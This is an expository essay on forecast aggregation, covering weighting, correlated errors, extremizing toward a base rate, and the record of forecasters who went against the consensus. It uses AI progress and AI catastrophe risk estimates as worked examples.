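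The best weights can also change over time. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists changes in the process being forecast as another reason estimated weights do worse than expected. This may be a serious problem for AI, because the forecaster who looked best while progress was speeding up may have been the one who always predicts fast progress, and that person will look much worse if it slows.

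*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives a different explanation. When two combinations weight the same forecasts differently, uncertainty in those forecasts can hide even large differences caused by the weights, so standard statistical tests will usually find no significant difference between the combinations. If that is right, some studies that seemed to show that better weights don't help may have failed to detect the improvement.

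Simple averages don't beat careful weighting by much. Smith and Wallis thought the average's lead in one of Stock and Watson's examples had no practical significance. But careful weighting usually doesn't improve forecasts enough to justify the effort and the risk of getting the weights wrong.

### Averaging a few good forecasters

A simple average does badly when some forecasters are much better than others, or when many are near copies of one another. Elliott and Liao looked for the panel on which it would do worst, assuming similar accuracy and no negative correlations. That panel had some people with independent errors and a large group who all made nearly the same forecast. For such a panel, the best approach is to drop the copies and take a simple average of everyone else.

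They turned this into a method. Try the average of every possible subset of at least three forecasters, including the whole panel, and keep whichever subset did best in the past. They compared it with the alternatives in simulations with 100 past forecasts each. The errors include a part that no forecaster could have predicted, which contributes 1.00 to every number here:

| Simulated panel | Simple average | Estimated weights | Best past subset |
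|---|---|---|---|
| Five forecasters, three of them near copies | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| Seven forecasters with random positive correlations | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

Choosing a subset improved accuracy a lot on the panel with copies and reduced it slightly on the ordinary one. In further simulations, Elliott and Liao allowed panels on which the best weights for some forecasters are negative, and there the estimated weights often beat the simple average. A weighting method that works well on one panel can therefore work poorly on another.

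Psychologists have reached a similar answer for human judgment. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Mannes, Soll and Larrick proposed ranking people by a sign of ability, such as their accuracy on several recent questions, and averaging the judgments of the top five. In simulations and 90 existing datasets, this did well in nearly all settings, while averaging everyone or relying on the single best judge did well in some and badly in others. In the paper's experiments, people disliked averaging a whole crowd and preferred to follow experts, but were willing to use a small selected group.

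Five forecasters are enough because the first few provide most of the benefit of averaging. If errors are independent, averaging five equally good forecasters' predictions removes 80% of one forecaster's error variance, and adding another 95 removes only 19 percentage points more. If those 95 are noticeably worse than the first five, adding them can easily make the average less accurate.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval in which AI bots answer the same questions as a team of ten professional human forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, a team of bots scores 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome and q is the probability the professionals gave it. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a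 team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 on average, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

A score of −12 means that the large team typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did. For the top ten, the shortfall was about 0.3% and not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The top ten were therefore about as good as the professionals, and adding 264 weaker bots made the team clearly worse. Many bot makers use the same few language models, so some of those bots probably shared errors, and the extra bots would have added little new information.

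In the spring round, Metaculus chose its top bots by their record on questions that the professionals had not answered. If it had chosen the ten that did best on the questions it was scoring, luck would have inflated the team's score. Teams of two to ten bots all scored about the same in that round.

Selecting forecasters works when they have records on similar questions. Nobody has such a record on AGI timelines, so anyone choosing a few experts has to use a substitute, such as accuracy on questions about AI one or two years ahead. People who forecast next year's benchmark scores well may also be better at forecasting AI in 2045, but this is an assumption, and a much weaker basis for selection than the one Metaculus had.

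### What averaging cannot remove

Forecasters who read the same papers and look at the same trend lines make similar mistakes, and shared mistakes don't cancel. If n forecasters have equal error variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding people shrinks the second term toward zero and does nothing to the first. However large the panel is, the error variance never falls below ρσ². The table sets σ² = 1, so each number is a share of a single forecaster's error variance:

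| Correlation between forecasters' errors | 1 forecaster | 5 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size carries at most as much information as two independent forecasters. At that correlation, LEAP's 264 experts and superforecasters would be worth about two independent forecasters. The true correlation among AI forecasters is unknown. Elliott and Liao found that most of the correlations among the professional economists were high, even after trying to remove the effect of shocks common to every forecast.

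Correlated errors can also make a simple average worse than one of its members. If the earlier pair, with typical errors of 1 and 1.2, had a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the simple average would have an error variance of 1.15, compared with 1.00 for the better forecaster alone. The best weights would be 129% on the better forecaster and −29% on the worse one. The negative weight makes sense because the two share most of their errors. When the worse forecaster is higher than the better one, both are probably too high, so the best guess is a little below the better forecaster's number. Claeskens and colleagues show that the best weight on the worse forecaster is negative whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger one, which is 0.83 here. But the best weights reduce error variance by only about 2% compared with following the better forecaster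 alone, which is too little to justify using negative weights on the basis of a few past forecasts.

Some of the error forecasters share comes from events no one could have foreseen, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips. Nobody can do better than the panel on that part of the error, so it is not a reason to depart from the consensus. A researcher can improve on the panel only where its mistakes were avoidable.

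Averaging does not reduce a bias that every forecaster shares, though that bias is an avoidable mistake. For example, 100 experts might forecast the year of some AI milestone, each with an independent error of about 15 years and a shared bias of ten years too late. One expert is typically off by 18 years (the square root of 15² + 10²). The average of all 100 is typically off by about 10.1 years, nearly all of it from the shared bias.

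The average also looks far more reliable than it is, because its standard error is computed from how much the experts differ from each other and does not measure any bias they share. That standard error is only 1.5 years, which could suggest that the true date is almost certainly within three years of the average. The gap between ESPAI's two dates for human-level AI shows that a shared bias can remain, since averaging hundreds of answers to each question did not remove the effect of the wording.

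Real crowds share biases, as the study that EconoTimes covered found, and forecasters of AI progress have probably shared one too. A shared bias is fairly simple to correct when forecasts resolve often. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes adjusting the combined forecast by its own past errors, so that if the average has recently been too low, the next one moves up. Correcting one average requires less estimation than correcting every forecaster separately. But this method needs frequent outcomes, and a forecast of AGI in 2050 may not produce its first for decades.

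Averages can also be too cautious, for the reason that Baron and colleagues gave, and changing anyone's weight does not fix that.

### When a researcher wants to overweight someone

Suppose a researcher thinks one of two experts is better and considers giving that expert 68% of the weight, as in the first example. If the researcher is right, the error variance falls from 0.91 under equal weights to 0.87. If the researcher has picked the wrong expert, it rises to 1.03. The loss is three times the gain, so the researcher needs to be more than 75% sure of the choice for the 68% weighting to beat equal weights.

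The 75% threshold does not depend on the numbers in the example. The extra error grows with the square of the distance from the best weight. Favoring the wrong expert puts the researcher twice as far from it as equal weights would, which makes the extra error four times as large. A bigger difference in skill between the experts raises both the possible gain and the possible loss, but the threshold stays the same. (This assumes that the researcher knows how big the difference in skill is, and is unsure only about who has more of it.)

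Someone who is less than 75% sure can still give their favored expert slightly more weight. At 75%, the best weight on that expert is 59%, which lowers the expected error by only about 1%. A researcher who feels strongly about which expert to trust should probably look for more evidence that this expert is better, since a larger weight without that evidence mostly adds risk.

The same reasoning applies to a researcher's own forecast, and people are also poor judges of their own accuracy. Having errors that are independent of the experts' errors is a better reason to give one's own forecast extra weight than a belief in one's own skill. Suppose a panel has 100 experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, and a researcher is exactly as accurate as each of them. If the researcher's errors have the same correlation with the experts' errors, the best weight on the researcher's own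 view is 1 in 101, about 1%. If the researcher's errors are independent of the panel's, the best weight is 34%. If each forecaster's error variance is 1, adding the independent forecast at that weight reduces the error variance from 0.51 for the panel average to 0.34, a far larger gain than any from knowing which of two experts was slightly better.

| Correlation between the researcher's errors and each expert's | Best weight on the researcher's view | Error variance of the combination |
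|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.44 |
| 0 | 34% | 0.34 |

A researcher who is no more accurate than any one of 100 experts can still deserve a third of the weight in an average with them, if the researcher's forecast rests on evidence or methods that the panel did not use. Unpublished results from inside an AI company might qualify. Thinking harder about the same graphs that the panel saw would reduce the researcher's error a little, but would not make it independent of the panel's error.

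AI forecasters are rarely completely independent, since nearly all of them have read the same few reports and models, and colleagues are especially unlikely to be. If the errors of ten colleagues have a correlation of 0.8, their forecasts together provide about as much information as those of 1.2 independent forecasters. A researcher whose whole office agrees with them has therefore learned very little about whether they are right.

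## When should an average be pushed closer to 0 or 1?

Ten forecasters who each give an event a 70% chance may together know enough to justify 90%. Their average is still 70%, because an average never falls outside the range of the forecasts. Some forecasters therefore extremize, which means moving the average further from a reference point, usually 50%. A researcher could use this method to argue that experts' forecasts of AI risk, properly combined, support a probability well above or below their average.

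### Why averages are underconfident

Baron and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. One is that the probability scale stops at 0 and 1, which makes errors near the ends lopsided. Suppose the best possible forecast from the available evidence is 5%, but half the forecasters say 28% and the other half say 0.7%. Their errors are the same size on the log-odds scale, yet the mean of their forecasts is 14%, nearly three times too high. Averaging their log-odds and converting back gives the correct 5%. The median also ends up near 5% when there are many forecasters whose errors fall equally often on either side.

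The other cause affects all three kinds of average. Forecasters who know they lack some of the evidence are cautious, and this makes each of them better calibrated. But if they lack different pieces of evidence, the group together has more than any one member, so an average of their forecasts is too cautious given their combined evidence.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) give an example in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* A coin lands heads some unknown fraction of the time, and every fraction is equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, and both see heads. Each should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4, which is higher than either expert's forecast. If the two experts had seen the same flip, 2/3 would be right.

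Averaging mostly reduces noise and does little to combine the forecasters' evidence. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, compared methods on forecasts from geopolitical tournaments and found that simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also drew out information spread across the forecasters. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best way to combine them. Even if each forecast is consistent with some body of evidence, the average is not consistent with any.

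### The formula and its factor

To extremize on the log-odds scale, average the forecasters' log-odds and multiply the distance between that average and a reference point by a factor d:

L = L₀ + d × (A − L₀)

Here A is the average log-odds, L₀ is the log-odds of the reference point and L is the log-odds of the final forecast. If d is 1, the average doesn't change. If d is more than 1, the average moves away from the reference point. If d is between 0 and 1, it moves closer, and statisticians call this antiextremizing. If the reference point is 50%, L₀ is 0 and the formula multiplies the average log-odds by d. With d = 2, a pooled forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 94% (16 to 1).

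Researchers have usually found d by trying many values on questions whose answers they already know. Baron and colleagues did this with forecasts of international events from nearly 2,000 people. They extremized the mean and the median away from 50%, separately for people who rated themselves as more or less expert on each question, and chose the factor with the lowest Brier score on 80 questions:

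| Forecasters | Average | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The median needed less extremizing than the mean, as expected if errors near the ends of the scale distort only the mean. Forecasts from self-described experts needed less than those from the others, presumably because the experts thought they were missing less information. After extremizing, the less expert group scored better.

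In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) applied a similar method to the average log-odds of more than 1,300 forecasters on 69 geopolitical events. *Aggregating forecasts*, a review of pooling methods, reports that this method had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and two more elaborate methods. The estimated range for the best factor was very wide, from 1.161 to 3.921. A pooled forecast of 70% becomes 73% at the bottom of that range and 97% at the top.

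Both studies chose the factor after seeing the answers. Some factor other than 1 will improve a group's past scores unless the group is already perfectly calibrated, so an improvement on old questions is weak evidence that the same factor will help on new ones. Baron and colleagues also report that the best factor in later data was sometimes below 1, probably because those forecasts were already too extreme.

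Neyman and Roughgarden instead derived the factor that does best in the worst case, when the person combining the forecasts knows the experts' shared starting point but not how much their evidence overlaps. A method scores 0 if it does no better than the starting point and 1 if it does as well as someone who knew everything the experts knew. With five experts, following one at random guarantees a score of 0.20, averaging 0.34 and extremizing 0.41.

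Their factor is about 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, or 1.73, as the group grows. It is a compromise, because no single factor does well at both extremes. The best factor is 1 if all the experts know the same things, but it can be 100 if each of 100 experts has a separate piece of the answer.

The guarantee also requires that evidence has diminishing returns, so that each expert adds less the more one already knows. This condition can fail, for example when two experts each see one of two hidden fair coins and forecast whether the coins match. Each must say 50%, although together they know the answer, so a formula that uses only their forecasts cannot recover it. The proof also concerns quantities such as GDP growth, so the theory doesn't cover applying its factor to log-odds.

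The factor has nevertheless worked well on Metaculus. These are the Brier scores of five methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, all of them giving more weight to recent forecasts:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Average log-odds | 0.116 |
| Average log-odds, extremized away from 50% | 0.111 |
| Average log-odds, extremized away from 36% | 0.106 |

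The last row uses the share of these questions that turned out "yes". Nobody could have known that share exactly in advance, but it was fairly stable over time, so a forecaster could have made a decent guess. Changing the reference point from 50% to 36% improved the score about as much as the original extremizing did.

### Why the reference point should be the base rate

It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, point out that a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though 40% is closer to 50%. Two experts who both say 30% have each found evidence of rain. If their evidence is different, the combined forecast should be above 30%, but pushing their average away from 50% would put it below 30%.

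Each expert's forecast already includes the base rate, so averaging two forecasts gives each expert's evidence only half the weight it deserves relative to the base rate. Extremizing the average away from the base rate corrects this.

Experts can also share evidence, and then the average counts that evidence more than once too. The 2017 paper has an example that is easy to adapt. Two analysts forecast whether a borrower will default, and at the start they consider every default rate equally likely. Someone who has then seen n borrowers, s of whom defaulted, should give the next one a (s + 1)/(n + 2) chance of defaulting. Each analyst has seen two borrowers, both of whom defaulted, so each says 75%. The right combined forecast depends on how many borrowers they have in common:

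| Borrowers seen by both analysts | Combined evidence | Right forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 defaults out of 4 | 83% |
| One | 3 defaults out of 3 | 80% |
| Both | 2 defaults out of 2 | 75% |

Shared evidence can even reverse the adjustment. Suppose the analysts share one borrower, but the second analyst saw one default and one repayment and so estimates 50%. The first analyst saw only defaults, so the shared borrower must have defaulted. Together they saw two defaults and one repayment, which justifies 60%. Their average of 62.5% is too far from the starting point of 50% because it counts the shared default twice.

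The published version of the paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2022), tested a method that can make the average more or less extreme. On several public datasets, it made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. It did so much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate, which makes sense because experts on opposite sides have evidence that partly cancels. In the 2017 version, the forecasts came from machine-learning models trained on the same data. AI experts who have read the same reports may be in a similar position.

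### Five forecasts of AI risk

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 11.6% and the median is 5%. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 5.7%.

The log-odds average is the most sensitive to very low forecasts, as Adamczewski's pairs showed, and the mean is the most sensitive to high ones. If the most worried expert says 80% instead of 40%, the mean rises to 19.6%, the log-odds average rises to only 8.0%, and the median stays at 5%. Choosing a kind of average therefore also means deciding whose extreme opinions should matter.

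The best average depends on why the experts disagree. If they all have roughly the same view and express it with random error, the mean is too high, for the reason that Baron and colleagues gave, and the median or the log-odds average is better. But if each expert holds a different one of five theories of how AI development will go, exactly one theory is right, and nobody can tell which, then each forecast has a one-in-five chance of being the correct one. In that case the overall risk is exactly the mean, 11.6%. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 8%, the decision to take it depends on which average is used.

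Both descriptions are partly true of AI risk. Many ESPAI respondents had hardly thought about extinction, and small changes of wording moved their answers. Much of the spread in that survey is probably noise, so its median of 5% may be a better summary than its mean of 16%. The safety leaders have thought about the question for years, yet the middle half of their answers still ranged from 14% to 50%. Their disagreement looks more like a clash of theories, which favors the mean.

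When experts hold rival theories, the result also depends on which quantity is averaged. Suppose one expert puts the *yearly* chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The mean is about 5% a year, which would make a catastrophe 93% likely over 50 years. But if one of the two experts is right, the chance over 50 years is either 99.5% or 4.9%, and the average of those is 52%. Whoever combines the forecasts should first work out what each theory implies for the question at hand, then take the mean.

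Now suppose someone extremizes the five forecasts. A factor of 1.5 is close to the 1.53 that Neyman and Roughgarden's formula gives for five experts. The table also includes a factor of 0.5, which moves the average halfway toward the reference point on the log-odds scale:

| Reference point | d = 0.5 | d = 1 (no change) | d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.7% | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
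| 1% | 2.4% | 5.7% | 12.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.7% | 31.9% |

With d = 1.5, extremizing away from 50% gives 1.5%, while extremizing away from a 1% base rate gives 12.9%, nearly nine times as much. Someone who starts from 50% would infer that all five experts had found evidence against a catastrophe, while someone who starts from 1% would infer that four had found evidence for one and the fifth had found nothing either way.

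A lower base rate raises the extremized forecast. The formula takes the experts' forecasts as given, so the lower the base rate, the stronger the evidence they must have found to reach 5.7%. With a base rate of 0.01%, the extremized forecast is 60%. AI has never caused human extinction, but the base rate can't be set to zero, because zero has no log-odds and the formula would give no answer.

### Can extremizing justify a departure on AI risk?

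The 12.9% figure is defensible only if all the experts started from a base rate of about 1%. They probably didn't, since there is no agreed base rate for a catastrophe caused by a new kind of technology. An expert who compares AI with electricity would start very low, while one who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species would start much higher. Part of the gap between the 1% and 40% forecasts would then come from different starting points, and extremizing treats that part as if it were evidence.

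The factor is just as hard to defend. From a 1% base rate, the average expert's evidence multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by about 6. If the five experts had entirely separate evidence, it would multiply the odds by 6 five times, and the forecast would be nearly 99%. Nobody would accept that forecast, because nobody believes that the experts' evidence is separate.

The more the experts' evidence overlaps, the less anyone can gain by extremizing, and Lichtendahl and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much less. For k equally informed experts, the weights on their forecasts add up to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between what any two of them know. This total plays about the same role as d. For five experts, it is 5 if ρ is 0, about 1.67 if ρ is 0.5 and about 1.19 if ρ is 0.8. With d = 1.19, extremizing the five forecasts away from a 1% base rate gives 7.8%, only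 two points above the unadjusted 5.7%. Extremizing them away from 50% gives 3.4%.

The experts also read one another. A person who can see everyone else's forecasts has probably already moved toward them, so their own number includes part of the group's evidence. For this reason, some forecasters argue that nobody should extremize public forecasts, least of all prices in a betting market. On Metaculus, where forecasters can see the community forecast, the community was underconfident by about 22% before 2020, by the site's own measure, but by only about 4% in the period after that. An extremizing factor that fitted the early years would have been too large for the later ones.

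Defenders of extremizing reply that it still worked on Metaculus, even though the forecasts were public. A factor of 1.5 improved scores on the most recent 330 questions at the time. They also argue that a community's confidence should change slowly enough that the best factor for the last 100 questions is a reasonable guess for the next 100. The evidence for this second claim is weak, since a version that updated its factor this way did about as well as the plain log-odds average over about 200 questions. The method also needs a steady supply of resolved questions, so that the factor can shrink as the forecasters improve.

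Questions about AI catastrophe don't provide the resolved forecasts needed to fit a factor for pushing an average closer to 0 or 1. A researcher could borrow a factor from another subject, but the result can be badly wrong. Baron and colleagues' factor for the median of their more expert group was 1.78, which pushes forecasts away from 50%. Applied to ESPAI's median of 5%, it gives 0.5%, a tenfold cut in the risk of extinction based on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office. A factor fitted to short-range AI questions would be a better choice. But experts who are too cautious about next year's benchmark scores may not be too cautious about extinction, and many of them could be overconfident about it.

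One can choose a factor without any resolved questions. In *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) use the forecasts themselves to estimate how much each expert knows and how much information any two experts share. The more the experts' information differs, the more the method tends to extremize. It was designed partly for events that happen only once, which makes it attractive for AI risk. But it assumes that every expert is well calibrated and that experts disagree only because they have different information. If experts on AI risk disagree partly because of noise and different starting points, the method will count this disagreement as separate evidence and probably extremize too much.

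The same paper also suggests why the right factor may still be above 1. Two people who watch the same campaign speech can learn different things if one listens to the content and the other watches how the candidate deals with the crowd. Similarly, a security engineer and an economist may notice different problems in the same report on an AI model. Their forecasts then contain some separate evidence, though much less than if they had read different reports.

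The expert who said 40% might also know something that the others don't. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, by Powell, Satopää and colleagues, presents a method for using such minority forecasts. It checks whether the forecasts are more lopsided than one would expect from their mean and spread, then moves the combined forecast toward or away from the minority, depending on whether past minorities were right. The method outperformed standard ones on a large set of geopolitical and general-knowledge questions. It would not single out the 40% forecast here, because the five forecasts are slightly less lopsided than expected (their skewness is 1.34, against an expected 1.81). One high number is unremarkable when most forecasts are near zero. For AI catastrophe, there is also no track record showing whether minorities tend to be right.

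A researcher who thinks the experts have different evidence can ask them what it is. If the expert who says 40% has seen unpublished test results, and the expert who says 10% knows how unprepared governments are, the researcher can combine the evidence directly, without guessing a factor. If both experts point to the same public reports, the factor should be close to 1, and the researcher has little reason to go outside the range of the ordinary averages, from 5% to 11.6%.

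## How have forecasters who defied the consensus done?

Nobody can yet check whether minority forecasts of AI catastrophe tend to be right, but researchers have scored thousands of forecasts in economics and politics. In those fields, people who became famous for defying the consensus have mostly forecast worse than their colleagues. A small group of forecasters, mostly unknown volunteers, did beat the crowd year after year.

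### People who called an extreme event

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied successful predictions of unlikely outcomes. They used forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 in the Wall Street Journal's Survey of Economic Forecasts, in which about 50 economists regularly predict figures such as inflation and interest rates. They called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction, then compared each economist's accuracy on extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) describes the method.

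Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall, according to *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013). The one who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six, had the worst record, missing the actual figures by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. The most accurate economists stayed closest to conventional wisdom.

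The economist Sung Won Sohn correctly forecast high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single signal predict them often, as Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. These people therefore make many of the correct extreme predictions, and a much larger number of wrong ones.

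Suppose a hundred people forecast each year whether the stock market will crash, and it crashes one year in ten. Ten of them predict a crash every year, and the other ninety never do. When a crash comes, the only people who predicted it are the ten who are wrong nine years out of ten, while the ninety who missed it are right that often.

Now add five people with real skill, who predict a crash in 80% of crash years and in only 10% of quiet years. The table shows how many people of each kind would, on average, pass three different tests:

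| Test | Skilled people who pass | Alarmists who pass | Skilled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called one crash | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Called two crashes | 3.2 | 10 | 24% |
| Called one crash and raised no alarm in one quiet year | 3.6 | 0 | 100% |

Requiring a second correct call makes the list slightly worse, because alarmists who predict a crash every year never miss one. Checking their forecasts for a single quiet year rules them all out. Real alarmists are less consistent, so it would take more than one quiet year, but false alarms are still far more informative than hits. Denrell likewise says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill.

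The field study covers one panel over three years, and its most striking number comes from one analyst. The result is probably not a quirk of those years, because Denrell and Fang also derived it from a formal model and reproduced it in two lab experiments. But the result doesn't show that all dissenters forecast badly. Someone who rarely leaves the consensus, and is usually right when they do, would have only a few correct extreme forecasts and a good overall record.

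Some forecasters may also publish bolder forecasts than they believe. Denrell chose the Journal's survey because he thought its forecasters had no incentive to exaggerate. But the economists Mitchell and Pearce studied the panel's interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts and found evidence that independent forecasters make more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. An independent consultant may gain more from one famous success than they lose from several forgotten misses.

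A short record can mislead in the same way as a single hit, because luck has had less time to even out. In *Evaluating Wall Street Journal Survey Forecasters*, Eisenbeis, Waggoner and Zha (2002) proposed a new way to rank the economists the Journal surveys. They observed that the people with the best records tended to be those who had forecast for only a short period (quoted in the Cato Institute's *Where Forecasting Went Right*).

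### Experts with one big theory

The best-known study of political experts is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as wars and economic growth, with some predictions made five years ahead. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models. They did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, but neither years of experience nor forecasting within their own specialty made them more accurate.

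The experts' accuracy did vary with their style of thinking. Tetlock used a questionnaire to sort them into "hedgehogs," who use one big theory to explain as much as possible, and "foxes," who draw on many smaller ideas and distrust grand schemes. He borrowed the labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs tended to agree, for example, that people are often too quick to abandon good ideas. Foxes forecast better on average than hedgehogs.

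Tetlock says in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs, forecasters who apply one theory everywhere, made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years. Such a forecaster will sometimes be the only person to see a surprise coming, but will be wrong in many other cases. A list of great predictions will therefore include many people whose next prediction deserves little weight.

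According to the economist John Kay, Tetlock also found that more famous experts made worse forecasts. Perhaps this is because journalists prefer confident guests, and hedgehogs are more confident. The finding matters to anyone who learns about a debate mainly from its best-known dissenters.

The experts in Tetlock's study had little reason to try hard, because it had no public winners and he had promised them anonymity (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). The results describe how experts usually forecast, and people competing to be accurate might do much better.

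### The forecasters who beat the crowd

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran such a competition from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams forecast hundreds of geopolitical events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Each year the project picked the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams.

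Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, compared these teams with other participants in the second year. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, because they count the error on "yes" and the error on "no" separately. The table covers questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Group in the second year | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
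|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Untrained people in ordinary teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters did as well in a question's first week as untrained people working alone did in the last week, when much more news was available. On yes-or-no questions, a well-calibrated forecaster who always gave the more likely answer a 64% chance would score 0.46, and one who always gave it 85% would score about 0.25.

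An average of many people's forecasts is harder to beat than one person's. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports the project's claims that ordinary teams beat the crowd's combined forecast by about 10%, prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15–30%. If each figure is a percentage reduction in the Brier score, as Kokotajlo thinks, superforecaster teams had scores roughly 40–50% lower than the crowd's. The project also beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts, who could see classified information, by 25–30%.

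About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with about 2% expected from luck alone. Across all participants, the correlation between accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, so someone well above average could expect to keep about two-thirds of their lead. Mellers and colleagues saw no sign that superforecasters fell back toward the average in the second year, but the superforecasters had just joined elite teams, which probably made them better and may have hidden some decline.

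These results don't show that the best forecasters did better by being contrarian. The average participant was already on the right side of 50% on 75% of days, and the project's best algorithm was on the right side on 86%. Much of the improvement probably came from giving higher probabilities sooner to outcomes that most people already favored. By Kokotajlo's account, the superforecasters usually changed their minds in many small steps, with an occasional big one. The project's combined and extremized forecast also did at least as well as the best individual superforecasters, so someone with an excellent record would have lost no accuracy by adopting the group's number, if the group combined its forecasts well.

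IARPA chose tournament questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, and most of them resolved within a year. The results therefore provide little evidence about someone who says 90% when everyone else says 2%, or about forecasts made decades ahead.

### Finding a minority that knows better

Sometimes a majority is wrong and a minority has the facts. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method in *Nature* in 2017 for detecting this before the answer is known. They ask each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how many other people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular".

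One of their examples is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much more famous. Suppose 60 people out of 100 say yes, and on average they expect 80% of the group to agree. The other 40 know the capital is Harrisburg but expect many people to get it wrong, so they predict that 65% of the group will say yes. The average prediction is 74% yes (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 65), but only 60% say yes. "No" is more popular than people predicted, and it is correct, even though most people said yes.

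The method works because people who know the right answer can often see why others will miss it, while people who hold the wrong answer don't know that a better-informed group exists. Asking people how confident they are doesn't help much, because both groups may feel sure.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, possibly cancerous skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, also say it is more accurate on questions whose obvious answer is wrong.

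The method needs honest answers, a fairly large group, and people who share roughly the same background beliefs about how common each opinion would be. (Other researchers have since developed a version for small groups that lack shared beliefs.) It can fail if people underestimate how many others hold a baseless view. Suppose 10 people in 100 believe a baseless theory and expect 15% of the group to agree with them, while the other 90 expect 3% to believe it. The average prediction is 4.2% and the real share is 10%, so the method counts the baseless theory as surprisingly popular.

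The method's successes also came from questions that already had an answer, which some respondents knew or could judge. Nobody knows yet how a distant event will turn out. The method might still reveal that a minority has better evidence, but that evidence would be weaker than knowing the capital of Pennsylvania.

### Two consensus failures

In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that a collapse in US housing would lead to wider financial trouble. The 2007–2008 financial crisis proved him right and most forecasters wrong. FT Alphaville reread the speech in 2011 and was impressed by the strength of its arguments as well as by its conclusion.

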